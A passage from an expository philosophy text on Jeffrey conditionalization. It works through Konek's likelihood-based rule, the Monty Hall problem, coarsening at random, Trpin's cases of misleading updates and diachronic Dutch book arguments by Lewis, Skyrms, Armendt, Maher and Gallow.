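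These replies show that Jeffrey's rule is compatible with undermining, but they require more of the agent. The finer update gave the right answer because its inputs were 16% for a white bean in red light and 4% for a white bean in ordinary light. If those figures had been swapped, it would have matched the coarse update. The agent needs background knowledge about lamps to know which inputs are right, so Christensen's complaint still applies. Credences in the separate propositions don't determine the inputs either. In Miller's example, someone who is 70% sure that a ball is red and 90% sure that it is spherical could have any credence from 60% to 70% that it is both. The partition also grows quickly. If the agent allows for ten possible faults in its eyes, its memory and the lighting, each present or absent, two cells become 2,048.

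### Konek's alternative

Konek's rule calculates the inputs from background beliefs. After an experience, the agent considers each possible world, meaning each full description of how things might be, and estimates the chance of having that very experience there. It then multiplies its old credence in each world by the estimate and rescales:

P_new(w) = estimate(w) × P_old(w) / (sum of the same product over all worlds)

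For the jelly bean, you might estimate the chance of this reddish look at 0.8 for a red bean in either light, 0.8 for a white bean in red light, and 0.05 for a white bean in ordinary light. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.08, 0.32, 0.08 and 0.02, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.5, gives the last column of the table. The arithmetic is the same as for virtual evidence, except that each world has its own likelihood. The agent doesn't need a prior opinion about the experience, which it may only be able to describe as "the one I just had".

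Konek considers a woman whose credence that she has HIV is 0.1% before she takes a test that is right 95% of the time. If she is certain to read the result correctly, a positive result raises that credence to about 1.9%. Suppose instead that she is so anxious that she has a 1% chance of misreading a negative result as positive. Only about 5% of results are positive, so a fair share of the results that look positive to her are misread negatives. After seeing "positive", she should be only 84% sure that the result was positive, and her credence that she has HIV should be about 1.6%.

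Konek also identifies two conditions under which his rule agrees with Jeffrey's. First, the experience must have the same chance in every world within a cell. Second, the ratio of its chances in any two cells must equal the factor by which the agent's odds between them change. For example, if the experience doubles the odds on one cell against another, its chance must be twice as high in the first. The jelly bean case fails the first condition, because a white bean is far more likely to look red under one lamp than the other.

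If only the between-cell requirement fails, the agent can still use Jeffrey's rule but must correct the inputs. Konek describes a pathologist who gives 50%, 25% and 25% to two cancers and a benign tumour. A look through the microscope inclines her towards 33%, 17% and 50%. She then judges that the chances of a look having this effect are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 in the three cases. Her corrected credences are 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%, so her credence in the first cancer is unchanged.

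Later evidence can also change the value of earlier evidence under this rule. In another example, someone flips a coin in the dark and gets an ambiguous impression of heads, which leaves her 80% sure that it landed heads. She flips again and gets an impression of tails. This suggests there is enough light to tell the two sides apart, so her credence that the first flip was heads rises to 94%.

Konek argues for his rule from accuracy instead of betting, assuming that closeness to the truth is the only thing that ultimately makes credences good. He scores inaccuracy so that an agent with coherent credences always expects its own credences to score best, and he adds up the scores over the agent's life. Each stage counts only in worlds where the experiences that led to it occur. Konek proves that for any sequence of credences that breaks his rule, some sequence that follows it has lower expected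 inaccuracy according to every possible assignment of objective chances. No alternative has this advantage over a sequence that follows the rule.

The rule this proof supports is permissive. Konek shows that following it is a form of what Jeffrey called *superconditioning*. The agent updates as if it had added a proposition describing the experience to its stock of propositions, conditioned on it, and then dropped it. Diaconis and Zabell proved that superconditioning can produce any new credences whose ratios to the old ones have an upper limit. Such a limit always exists here, because the proof assumes finitely many possibilities, each with positive initial credence. Konek's version excludes some updates only because it also requires the agent to respect the *Principal Principle*, under which credences should match the objective chances where the agent knows them. Two agents with the same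 prior and the same experience can therefore disagree widely while both follow the rule.

Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, attributes the problem to evidence whose significance depends on which background theory is true, and proposes a different holistic rule. Park, in *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes*, argues from accuracy, as Konek does, but defends Jeffrey's rule, or at least rigidity, for a type of experience Park calls "Jeffrey partial learning". This need not contradict Konek, whose rule also agrees with Jeffrey's for some experiences.

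### The Monty Hall problem

Rigidity can also fail because someone chose what the agent would learn. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, with goats behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to show a goat. He opens door 3 and offers to let you switch to door 2.

If you condition on "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 go from 1/3 each to 1/2 each, and you have no reason to switch. But you have learned something stronger, namely that the host *opened* door 3. Suppose that when the car is behind door 1 he chooses between the other two at random. The probability that he opens door 3, together with each position of the car, is then:

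- Car behind door 1: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6
- Car behind door 2: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- Car behind door 3: 1/3 × 0 = 0

Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so switching gives you the better chance of winning. Your credence in door 1, given that the car is not behind door 3, was 1/2 before the host acted and is 1/3 afterwards, so rigidity has failed.

The answer depends on the host's habits. If he opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1, your credence in door 1 should become q / (1 + q) after he opens door 3. This equals 1/2 only if q is 1, meaning that he opens door 3 whenever he can. But then the simple calculation is wrong when he opens door 2, because he does that only if the car is behind door 3. Grünwald and Halpern give this argument in *Updating Probabilities* for a similar puzzle about three prisoners and a jailer. Whatever the jailer's habits,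 conditioning on the content of his statement gives the wrong credence for at least one of the two things he might say.

### Coarsening at random

Grünwald and Halpern call the set of possible positions of the car the *naive space*. The *sophisticated space* also includes what the host does in each case. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, but it can be hard. The agent may not know how the host chooses, or even what his options were. The space can also be very large. If 100 patients may each be sick or healthy, the naive space already has 2^100 possibilities, and the sophisticated space must also include what a doctor might say about them. It is therefore useful to know when conditioning in the naive space is good enough.

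The answer is a condition from statistics called *coarsening at random*, or CAR. Suppose the agent learns that the true world is in some set U, and that whatever it learns is true. Conditioning on U in the naive space is correct if and only if:

P(agent observes U | w) is the same for every world w in U that has positive probability.

In the Monty Hall problem, U contains two worlds. The host opens door 3 with probability 1/2 in the world where the car is behind the contestant's door, and with probability 1 in the world where it is behind the other door that stays closed.

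CAR always holds if the possible observations never overlap, as when a gauge shows one of several separate ranges. Grünwald and Halpern prove that no other arrangement guarantees it. If there are just two possible observations and they overlap, as in Monty Hall, CAR cannot hold for both unless the probability of the overlap is 0 or 1. With three, it can hold in a few special cases. For example, if exactly two of three statements are true, any two might be the true ones, and a speaker reports one true statement, CAR holds only if the speaker picks between the two true statements with equal probability.

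CAR also holds if a sensor is chosen independently of the state of the world and then reports which of its own non-overlapping ranges contains that state. Grünwald and Halpern show that this procedure does not cover every case of CAR, but a version that sometimes discards a reading and tries again does.

Medical statisticians rely on coarsening at random (CAR) when patients drop out of a trial. If dropping out has nothing to do with how well the drug works, they can estimate its effect from the patients who stay. But in one study, physicians judged that the effect on the dropouts was very different from the effect on those who stayed. Statisticians can't tell from the data alone whether CAR holds, because any pattern of observations is compatible with some distribution that satisfies it, so they need to know why the patients left.

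### Selective reports and Jeffrey's rule

Grünwald and Halpern extend the condition to uncertain evidence. Let the report C assign a probability to each cell U1, …, Un of a partition. They assume that the report is *accurate*, in the sense that when the agent receives C, the probability of each cell really is the one in the report. Jeffrey's rule then gives the same answer as conditioning in the sophisticated space if and only if:

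For every cell Ui and every world w in Ui with positive probability, P(agent receives C | w) = P(agent receives C | Ui).

Undermining and selective reporting both make Jeffrey's rule fail because they violate Konek's within-cell requirement. In each case, the evidence is more likely under one possibility than under another in the same cell. A white bean is more likely to look reddish under a red lamp than under an ordinary one, and the host is more likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 than if it is behind door 1.

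A hedged report can violate the rigidity condition even if its figures are perfectly calibrated. Suppose you are buying a house and think there is a 60% chance that the roof is sound and a 30% chance that the basement is damp, and you consider the two independent. The seller's surveyor tells you that he is 80% sure the roof is sound. Jeffrey's rule moves the roof to 80% and leaves the basement at 30%. But suppose he brings up the roof with every buyer of a damp house, to keep the conversation away from the basement, but with only a third of buyers of dry houses. His remark is then three times as likely if the basement is damp, whatever the state of the roof. You should still adopt his 80% for the roof, but the odds on damp should go from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%.

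Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure that always satisfies the generalised condition. It picks a report at random, then picks a cell using the probabilities in the report, and finally picks a world within that cell from a fixed distribution. Given the cell, the report is therefore independent of which world is picked. They conclude that naive updating is justified only in "quite special cases", and that Jeffrey's rule needs even more stringent conditions than ordinary conditioning. Their theorems show how restrictive these conditions are, but not how often they hold in practice. An instrument whose errors depend only on the quantity it measures satisfies the generalised condition, but a person who has reasons for choosing what to mention often will not.

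Some reports do not give probabilities for a partition. In Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, a soldier is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters tells her by radio that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in the Red headquarters area. A common method, which includes Jeffrey's rule as a special case, is to choose, from the credences that fit the report, those closest to the old ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This raises her credence in Blue territory from 50% to about 53%, although the message seems to contain no news about Blue. Grünwald and Halpern show that when a report gives probabilities for two overlapping sets, the method almost never agrees with conditioning in the sophisticated space. They mention that in many situations an agent would do better to ignore the extra information.

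### When rigidity is not enough

Rigidity requires only that credences conditional on each cell of the partition stay fixed, so an agent can satisfy it and still be misled by its new credences for the cells themselves. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, constructs cases in which this error builds up until the agent is nearly certain of a falsehood.

Freya, a microbiologist, knows that her sample contains one of two strains of bacteria and gives each a credence of 50%. A certain characteristic is present in 75% of the parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. Her sample is in fact strain B. She inspects 40 different parts, and each time her instrument leaves her 70% sure that the characteristic is present, which it is. She updates on "present" and "absent" by Jeffrey's rule each time, and her credence in strain A, the wrong strain, rises to 60% after one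 inspection, 80% after five, 89% after ten and 99% after forty.

Rigidity holds throughout, because the strain affects what Freya sees only through whether the characteristic is present. The trouble is that she expected to find it. At the start her credence that it would be present in the first part was the average of 75% and 100%, or 87.5%, so 70% is a fall. Trpin shows that Jeffrey's rule raises the credence in a hypothesis H exactly when this product is positive:

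(P_new(E) − P_old(E)) × (P(E|H) − P_old(E))

For strain A both factors are negative, so their product is positive.

Trpin's first theorem generalises the case. If the agent's new credence in E is no higher than the lowest probability any hypothesis gives E, the hypothesis that gives E that probability gains credence with every update. This holds for any number of hypotheses and any priors, provided no hypothesis is already certain. If Freya had begun 99% sure of strain B, her credence in it would have fallen to 53% after two inspections.

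Freya can be fairly confident in each observation and still end up favouring the wrong strain. If she is always q sure that the characteristic is present, with q between 0.75 and 1, her credence in strain A converges to (1 − q) / 0.25. At that point, the probability of the characteristic, averaged over her hypotheses by her credence in each, equals q. Her credence in strain A ends at 80% if she is 80% sure each time and at 40% if she is 90% sure. She favours the truth only if she is more than 87.5% sure each time.

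Similar failures occur in more realistic cases, where the agent considers more than two hypotheses and is not equally sure every time. Trpin gives Freya five strains, in which the characteristic is present in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of parts. The 100% strain is the true one. Her certainty alternates between 90% and 60%, and after 250 inspections she is 99% sure of the 75% strain, because 75% is her average certainty. If her certainty instead varies at random between 70% and 80%, she takes about 6,850 inspections on average in his simulations to become that sure. These failures appear only after long sequences of updates, and the first few often look harmless.

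### Was Freya's evidence misleading?

A defender of Jeffrey's rule can say that the evidence misled Freya and the rule is not to blame, but this defense depends on what counts as misleading. Trpin calls evidence misleading only if it makes the agent more than 50% sure of something false, and Freya's evidence never did that. His critic counts any experience as misleading if it moves the agent away from the truth. Each of Freya's experiences did so, because the characteristic was present and the experience lowered her credence that it was.

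Trpin replies with the example of a die that has either six blue faces or four blue and two red. The die is all blue, and an observer in dim light is 70% sure after every roll that it landed blue. If she starts with 1% credence that the die is all blue, every update moves her towards the truth, so the evidence is not misleading even by the critic's standard. Yet her credence never rises above 10%, because at 10% she already expects blue with probability 70%.

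The critic still has the stronger argument. When Freya goes from 87.5% to 70%, she treats the first look as 3:1 evidence against the characteristic. For the observer of the die, the evidence for blue shrinks to zero as her expectation approaches 70%. If Freya had treated each look as virtual evidence of 7:3 in favour of the characteristic, each look would have multiplied the odds on strain B by 7/6, and after 40 inspections she would have been 99.8% sure of the true strain.

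The case also conflicts with Grünwald and Halpern's accuracy requirement if Freya knows in advance how sure she will be. If she expects to be 70% sure at every inspection, and expects that figure to be accurate, she should already be 70% sure that the characteristic is present. But the characteristic is at least 75% likely with either strain. In Konek's terms, the within-cell requirement holds but the between-cell requirement fails, so she should keep the partition and correct the inputs.

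Trpin considers a similar response, which is to deny that the same experience should produce the same credence in everyone. He imagines three people looking at a murky photograph of a die. One is 99.9% sure that the die is all red, another that it is all blue, and the third that it has three faces of each colour. If the photograph makes each of them exactly 50% sure that the die landed red, Jeffrey's rule makes the first two lose their strong opinions but leaves the third person's unchanged. It seems more reasonable for all three to ignore the photograph.

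Trpin finds this hard to disagree with, but he sees two problems. If agents may decide case by case whether an experience is significant enough to update on, they can excuse any bad result afterwards by saying that they should not have used the rule. And if they decide by consulting their priors, a bad prior can lead them to dismiss the evidence against it. For example, an observer who is 99% sure of the wrong die could dismiss the observations that would have moved her towards the right one. Trpin also mentions a rival rule that gives extra weight to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, but an agent that follows it may be open to a Dutch book.

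Likelihood ratios avoid both problems, because the prior affects the agent's final credence but not how strong it takes the evidence to be. They require Freya to know how much more often her instrument gives this impression when the characteristic is present than when it is absent, which she could find out by testing it on known samples. Someone who half-recognises Gielgud's voice on a recording has usually not run such a test, and may have only the new credence to work with.

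## Does a Dutch book force an agent to use Jeffrey conditioning?

Skyrms and Brad Armendt each tried to defend Jeffrey's rule by constructing a Dutch book that would guarantee a bookie a profit against any agent that broke the rule. Both extended an argument for ordinary conditionalization that David Lewis devised and Paul Teller reported in 1973. Their books work only against an agent that already treats its evidence as affecting other matters solely through the partition. In some situations a bookie can also make a Dutch book against an agent that follows Jeffrey's rule exactly.

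### Lewis's book in numbers

Take the agent at the window again, with rounder figures. It has credence 0.5 that it is snowing and credence 0.8 that the train is late given snow. But it plans to adopt a credence of only 0.6 in a late train if it sees snow. This is part of its *update plan*, a rule that fixes in advance what the agent will believe after each thing it might learn. The bookie knows the plan and makes up to three trades:

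1. Before the agent looks, he sells it a bet on a late train for 0.80, with a refund if it is not snowing.
2. He also sells it a ticket that pays 0.20 if it is snowing. The agent's credence in snow is 0.5, so it pays 0.10.
3. If the agent sees snow, he buys a ticket on a late train from it for 0.60, which is now its price.

| | Snow, train late | Snow, train on time | No snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet, bought for 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
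| Ticket on snow, bought for 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Ticket on a late train, sold for 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | no trade |
| Net result | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

If it snows, the agent sells for 0.60 a bet that it bought for 0.80. The ticket on snow spreads that loss of 0.20 so that the agent loses whether or not it snows. Skyrms (1993) shows in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* that the sure loss always equals the gap between the two prices multiplied by the agent's credence in the evidence. If the agent planned to move to 0.9 instead, the bookie would buy the conditional bet, sell the later ticket, and halve the size of the ticket on snow. The agent would then lose a sure 0.05.

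Losing money on bets made at different times is not always a sign of irrationality. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, describes someone who pays 0.60 for a ticket on A, then gets evidence that lowers their credence in A to 0.4, and pays 0.60 for a ticket on not-A. They have spent 1.20 to receive 1. They did nothing wrong, because the evidence might have raised their credence in A instead, and then they would not have bought the second ticket. Lewis's bookie doesn't rely on such luck, because he settles beforehand what he will offer in each case. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, stresses that the bookie knows no more than the agent about which of those offers he will end up making.

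Skyrms traces the loss to the agent putting two prices on the same thing, which is also the fault in the static case. The agent can bet on a late train given snow by making a conditional bet now, or by setting the money aside and betting later if it snows. It prices the first at 0.80 and the second at 0.60.

David Christensen objects that the agent never holds both prices at once. It would pay 0.80 before it sees the snow and 0.60 afterwards, so the three trades never all look fair from a single point of view. One reply is that the agent's plan already conflicts with its credences today, but this works only if the agent has a plan. According to Gallow, an agent that picks its new credences on a whim escapes the book, because the bookie cannot tell beforehand which way to trade. Skyrms agrees that the theorem does not show that an agent must have an updating rule.

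### The converse, and what both theorems assume

In 1987 Skyrms proved that agents who plan to conditionalize are not exposed to a Dutch book. If they were, Lewis's result would give little reason to conditionalize. Suppose the agent's price for a bet on a late train will be 0.80 after it sees snow. If it plans to conditionalize, it would already trade a conditional bet at that price today. So anything a bookie could get by waiting, he could also get by betting today, and by the static converse theorem, no Dutch book is possible with bets at today's coherent prices.

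In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla states Lewis's theorem for an agent that will learn exactly one member of a finite partition and starts with a positive credence in each member. The theorem also relies on the background assumptions that the agent has a plan the bookie knows, is willing to buy or sell bets at its fair price, values money linearly, and accepts bets together that it would accept separately, even when some come before the evidence and some after.

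The condition of positive credence excludes many scientific measurements. If a sonar reading can take any value in a continuous range, each exact value has probability zero, so calculating conditional credence with the usual ratio would require dividing by zero. Rescorla proves a Dutch book theorem and a converse for a more general rule that covers such readings, assuming that the addition rule holds for infinite lists of propositions. Rescorla does not use the theorems to argue that the rule is rational, because vulnerability to bookies might be a practical defect rather than a defect in the agent's beliefs.

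The converse theorem also needs a limit on the number of bets, or at least on their size. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, discusses an example by Vann McGee, in which someone takes an infinite series of bets on a fair coin:

- The first bet loses 1 if the first toss is heads and wins 3 if it is tails.
- The second loses 4 if the first toss is tails and wins 12 if the first tail comes on the second toss.
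- The third loses 12 if the first tail comes on the second toss and wins 32 if it comes on the third.

Each bet in the series has an expected gain of 1 but also cancels the winnings of the one before, and a person who accepts them all is certain to lose 1, even with perfectly coherent credences. Lopez-Wild attributes this loss to the stakes, which grow without limit. If the running total of gains and losses must stay within some fixed bound, credences that obey the infinite addition rule are safe from a sure loss even against infinitely many bets.

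### Skyrms's book for uncertain evidence

Lewis's Dutch book works only if the agent becomes certain of something, and a glance by candlelight doesn't make the agent certain. Skyrms adds a later step in which the agent becomes certain. In his example, someone sees a jelly bean in dim light and posts odds on its colour and flavour. An announcer then gives the true colour, and the person posts odds again.

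The same setup applies to the shopkeeper and her cloth. Before the glance, she has credence 0.3 that the cloth is green and credence 0.4 in a sale given green. Suppose she plans to violate rigidity by raising her credence in a sale given green to 0.6 after the glance, whatever the glance does to her credence in green. She also plans to have credence 0.6 in a sale if the announcer then says "green".

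Before the glance, the bookie buys from her a bet on a sale for 0.40, which she must refund if the cloth is not green. If the announcer says "green", he sells her the same bet for 0.60, so she loses 0.20 if the cloth is green and nothing otherwise. To spread the loss over both outcomes, he also sells her, before the glance, a bet that pays 0.20 if the cloth is green, for 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. She is then certain to lose 0.06, whatever the colour and whatever she makes of the glance.

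She might instead plan to give a sale a probability of 0.6 conditional on green after the glance, but return to 0.4 if she then hears that the cloth is green. After the glance, the bookie sells her the conditional bet for 0.60, and if she learns that the cloth is green, he buys a ticket on a sale from her for 0.40. This is Lewis's Dutch book again. If the glance left her 70% sure of green, a side bet guarantees that she loses 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14.

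She is therefore safe from a Dutch book only if her credence in a sale after hearing "green" equals both the conditional credence in a sale given green that she had before the glance and the one she had after it. Those two conditional credences must then be equal, which is rigidity for green. Repeating the argument for every colour and every proposition gives Jeffrey's rule.

The argument depends on how Skyrms defines an update plan. The glance supplies no proposition for the plan to use as input, so he treats the plan as a list of permitted sequences. Each sequence consists of initial credences, credences after the glance, an announced colour and final credences. He requires that the final credences depend only on the initial ones and the announced colour. This ensures that the person only saw the jelly bean and did not taste it.

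The Dutch book argument depends heavily on this requirement. Suppose the glance could also show the shopkeeper how well the cloth was woven, so that her credence in a sale given green might rise to 0.5 or fall to 0.3. A bookie who trades the conditional bet with her at 0.40 before the glance does not know whether he can close it later at a profit. This Dutch book therefore no longer works against her, even though she violates rigidity.

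Skyrms also proved a converse. If the shopkeeper follows Jeffrey's rule, she is safe in this game as long as her plan is *catholic*, meaning that it allows the glance to leave her with any non-zero credences in the colours. Rigidity alone would not protect her. If every glance she allowed for raised her credence in green, the bookie could buy a ticket on green from her at 0.30 and sell it back later at a higher price.

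Someone who half-recognises Gielgud's voice may never find out who the reader was. Gallow points out that Skyrms's argument therefore needs the further premise that if a plan would lose money when someone later reveals the truth, it is also irrational when nobody will. The Dutch book does not establish this premise, though it is plausible, because the agent's response to the voice should hardly depend on whether someone will read out the credits.

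### Armendt's version

Armendt's Dutch book in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* doesn't need the announcement. The bookie trades conditional bets before and after the glance. If the shopkeeper's plan always raises her credence in a sale given green from 0.4 to 0.6, he buys the conditional bet from her at 0.40 before the glance and sells it back at 0.60 afterward. She loses 0.20 if the cloth is green, and a side bet ensures that she also loses if it isn't.

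It is harder to construct a Dutch book against a plan that raises her conditional credence after some glances and lowers it after others. Suppose she will move to 0.3 if the glance leaves her less than half sure of green, and to 0.5 otherwise. Before the glance, the bookie sells her a bet on a sale. The bet stands only if the cloth is green *and* she ends up less than half sure that it is. If she ends up less than half sure, he buys a bet on a sale given green from her at 0.30. She loses 0.10 if both conditions hold, provided she paid 0.40 for the first bet, and a side bet again spreads the loss.

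To put a price on the first bet, she needs credences about what her own credence in green will be. She will pay 0.40 only if she satisfies an independence condition:

P_old(sale | green, and I end up less than half sure of green) = P_old(sale | green)

Armendt finds such conditions plausible for most propositions. For example, given that a coin is fair, the probability of heads on the tenth toss is 1/2, even if the first nine tosses will make you doubt that it is fair. But the condition fails for propositions about your own future beliefs, and for anything correlated with those beliefs. In those cases, an agent can break Jeffrey's rule without exposing itself to this Dutch book.

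The jelly bean under the red lamp is a case of this kind. If the bean is white but you become fairly sure that it is red, the light is probably red, so your future credence is evidence about the lamp even given the bean's colour. Skyrms's requirement on the final credences and Armendt's independence condition both exclude the cases where rigidity fails. The two books give an agent a reason to use Jeffrey's rule once it has decided that an experience bears on other matters only through the partition, but they do not help it decide whether that is so.

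Armendt also assumes that the agent and the bookie both know in advance which propositions the experience will affect directly. Listing every proposition to avoid omitting any would make the independence condition much more demanding and leave no other credences for Jeffrey's rule to determine. Armendt's version relies on credences about one's own later credences. Skyrms thinks these solve a slightly different problem from Jeffrey's, since the agent in Jeffrey's problem learns nothing for certain.

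### Would the agent see the book coming?

The agent knows its own plan, so it can often work out what the bookie is doing. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) develops a point by Isaac Levi and argues that the agent will then refuse the first bet. The agent at the window can foresee that it will sell at 0.60 if it sees snow, and that buying at 0.80 today will therefore lead to a certain loss, while refusing would lose it nothing. Maher compares this with someone who thinks rain is 50% likely but turns down an even bet on it because he would owe tax on his winnings and could not deduct his losses.

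Perhaps the agent is not sure the second offer will come. Maher replies that accepting the first bet might then be reasonable, but the loss would no longer be certain, and risking a loss for a gain is not irrational. He thinks Lewis's and Armendt's Dutch books both fail for this reason.

Skyrms answered that Maher's calculation assumes that the bookie leaves if the agent refuses. If he stays, he can still offer 0.60 for a ticket on a late train after it snows, and the agent will accept. By its present credences that ticket will be worth 0.80 if it snows, so the agent expects to lose 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 by refusing today, the same as by accepting. If the bookie pays the agent an extra 0.01 on every trade, accepting today has an expected loss of 0.075 and refusing has one of 0.095, because accepting brings two more trades. The agent therefore prefers to accept, even though it foresees the Dutch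 book.

If the bookie started with the same credences as the agent and conditionalizes, he will value the ticket at 0.80 after seeing the snow, so he will be glad to buy it for 0.60.

Skyrms is right that foresight does not protect the agent, but his reply changes the objection. An agent that refuses to trade today is no longer certain to lose, since it will gain 0.60 from the later sale if the train is on time. The remaining objection is that the plan is bad by the agent's present credences, because it will lead the agent to sell something for less than the agent now expects it to be worth. This is a fair criticism of an agent that can choose its plan, but not of one that knows that something will distort its beliefs.

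Maher's main example is about distortion. You are certain now that you cannot drive safely after ten drinks, and certain that after ten drinks you would think you could. You also think there is a 50% chance that you will have ten drinks tonight, perhaps against your will. The bookie offers you two bets:

- The first, offered now, wins 2 if you get drunk and cannot drive safely, loses 2 if you get drunk and can, and loses 1 if you stay sober.
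- The second, offered only if you get drunk, wins 1 if you can drive safely and loses 3 if you cannot.

If you accept each bet when he offers it, you lose 1 in every case. Maher says you should foresee this and refuse the first bet. But suppose, as in Skyrms's reply, that the bookie will find you tonight whatever you do now. By your present credences, refusing the first bet then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so you should accept the certain loss of 1. This is not irrational, because it insures you against your own later judgement.

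Skyrms agreed that rationality does not require coherence at all costs. His example is Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail towards them. Ulysses should not become certain now that he would be safe if he heard the song, just so that his later change of mind will count as conditionalizing.

Maher did not reject the updating rules altogether. He proved that, other things being equal, an agent never expects to do better by choosing an act that will make it depart from conditionalization or Jeffrey's rule than by choosing one that will not. But other things are not equal if, for example, you can bet on a coin toss, winning 1 if you are right and losing 2 if you are wrong, and there is a 90% chance that a friend knows how the coin will land. He is so persuasive that you would be certain of whatever he told you. If you don't talk to him, you won't bet. If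 you do, you will bet with too much confidence, but your expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70. You should therefore talk to him even though you know that you will overreact.

### What else might the agent have learned?

A *learning scenario* lists everything an agent might learn, whether or not it does. Each item is the strongest proposition that the agent would become certain of. Lewis assumed that the items exclude one another, as "snow" and "no snow" do. Gallow asks what happens when they overlap.

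Suppose you are waiting to take part in an experiment. The room ahead contains an object that is green or blue and is a sphere or a cube, and you know that it is not a blue cube. The experimenter will either light the room so that you can see the object's colour but not its shape, or keep it dark and let you feel the shape. A truthful friend comes out and tells you that you will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical. You have credence 1/3 in each remaining possibility: a green cube, a blue sphere and a green sphere.

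Learning that the object is green rules out the blue sphere, and learning that it is spherical rules out the green cube. In either case, conditionalizing raises your credence in a green sphere to 1/2. A bookie can therefore buy a ticket on a green sphere from you now for 1/3 and sell you one later for 1/2.

| | Green sphere | Green cube or blue sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket sold before entering, for 1/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 |
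| Ticket bought after leaving, for 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Net result | −1/6 | −1/6 |

You conditionalized correctly and lost 1/6 for certain. The bookie did not need to know which fact you had learned, because your later price was the same either way. Gallow extends the strategy to many, but not all, other overlapping learning scenarios.

You would not avoid the loss by raising your credence in a green sphere to 1/2 straight away, even though you know that it will end up there. If you start from 1/2, with 1/4 on each of the other possibilities, conditionalizing will take you to 2/3. If you start from 2/3, it will take you to 4/5. The adjustments stop only when you are certain that the object is a green sphere or certain that it isn't, and you have no evidence for either.

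It is possible to escape by not conditionalizing. For example, you could leave your credence in a green sphere at 1/3 whatever you learn. Gallow shows that there are infinitely many safe plans. In this example, each of them corresponds to a number q between 0 and 1, and your credence in a green sphere should become:

- q / (1 + q) if you learn that the object is green
- (1 − q) / (2 − q) if you learn that it is spherical

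You can read q as the chance that you would learn the colour if the object were a green sphere. The first formula is then the one for the host in the Monty Hall problem. Setting q to 1/2 gives 1/3 in both cases. Conditionalizing would give 1/2 in both cases, which no value of q does.

### Overlapping Jeffrey shifts

The same thing can happen with uncertain evidence. In a variant of the experiment, you either glimpse the object in very dim light or brush your hand against it. Your friend tells you that you will become more confident, but not certain, either that it is green or that it is spherical. Suppose you start with credence 2/3 in each, and your credence in one of them will rise to 5/6.

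Your credence in a green sphere starts at 4/12. If the glimpse raises your credence in green to 5/6, Jeffrey's rule keeps your credence in a sphere given green at 1/2, so your credence in a green sphere becomes 5/6 × 1/2 = 5/12. If touching the object raises your credence in a sphere to 5/6, the same calculation gives 5/12. The bookie buys a ticket on a green sphere from you at 4/12 before you update and sells you one at 5/12 afterwards, so you lose 1/12 for certain by following Jeffrey's rule.

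Skyrms's converse theorem does not rule out a Dutch book here, because it applies only when every possible shift is on the same partition. One of these shifts is on colour and the other is on shape.

### Gallow's conclusion about evidence

Suppose three people with the same credences are waiting to enter the original room, and the friend tells each of them something different. Ann will learn either that the object is green or that it is blue. Ben will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical. Cleo will learn either that it is cubical or that it is spherical.

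1. Ann's possible discoveries exclude each other, so Lewis's book applies to her. If she learns that the object is green, she must raise her credence in a green sphere to 1/2 or be open to a Dutch book.
2. Cleo's possible discoveries also exclude each other. If she learns that the object is spherical, she must likewise move to 1/2.
3. Ben might learn what Ann learns or what Cleo learns. If the right response depends only on one's earlier credences and the evidence, he should move to 1/2 in either case.
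4. But if Ben plans to do that, a bookie can take 1/6 from him for certain.

So either rational agents can be open to Dutch books, or Ann and Ben should respond differently to the same discovery from the same starting point. Gallow calls the second view *contrastive*, because it makes the right response to evidence depend on what else the agent might have learned. Conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule, as philosophers usually state them, take no account of that. The Dutch book arguments for these rules assume that rational agents are never open to Dutch books, so anyone who accepts that premise has to reject the rules in their usual form.

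One response is to restrict conditionalization to learning scenarios that form a partition. Another, which Christensen prefers, is to deny that being open to a diachronic Dutch book is irrational. Someone who takes that view can still defend conditionalization with other arguments, such as those from accuracy. Gallow notes that most of these do not mention what else the agent might have learned. But such a person cannot also use Lewis's Dutch book to support conditionalization.

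### Should Ben condition on having learned it?

A natural reply is that Ben learns both that the object is green and *that he has learned* this. He will learn exactly one of the two facts, so "I learned that it is green" and "I learned that it is spherical" form a partition, and he can condition on whichever is true. If he thinks he would learn the colour of a green sphere half the time, his credence that he will learn "green" is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. His credence in a green sphere after learning "green" is then (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, the same as before, and the bookie has no sure profit.

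This reply removes the conflict. Ann and Ben now start with different credences about what they will learn, so the usual rule can give them different answers. In practice, though, when Ben sets his prior credences, he still has to consider what else he might have learned and how likely each discovery was in each case.

The reply requires that agents always know what their total evidence is, and Gallow argues that they don't. One of his arguments comes from Timothy Williamson. You glimpse a distant clock face with no markings, and the most you learn about the hour hand is that it points somewhere between one o'clock and three o'clock. You also know that your eyesight isn't sharp enough to rule out every position just beyond the hand. So if the hand were exactly at three, you would not have learned that it was no further than three. If you knew that you had learned it was no further than three,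 you could work out that it was not exactly at three. But then you would know more about the hand than the most you learned.

Memory raises a similar problem. If someone has tampered with your memory so that you seem to remember something false, you lack the evidence you think you have, and you have no sign that it is missing.

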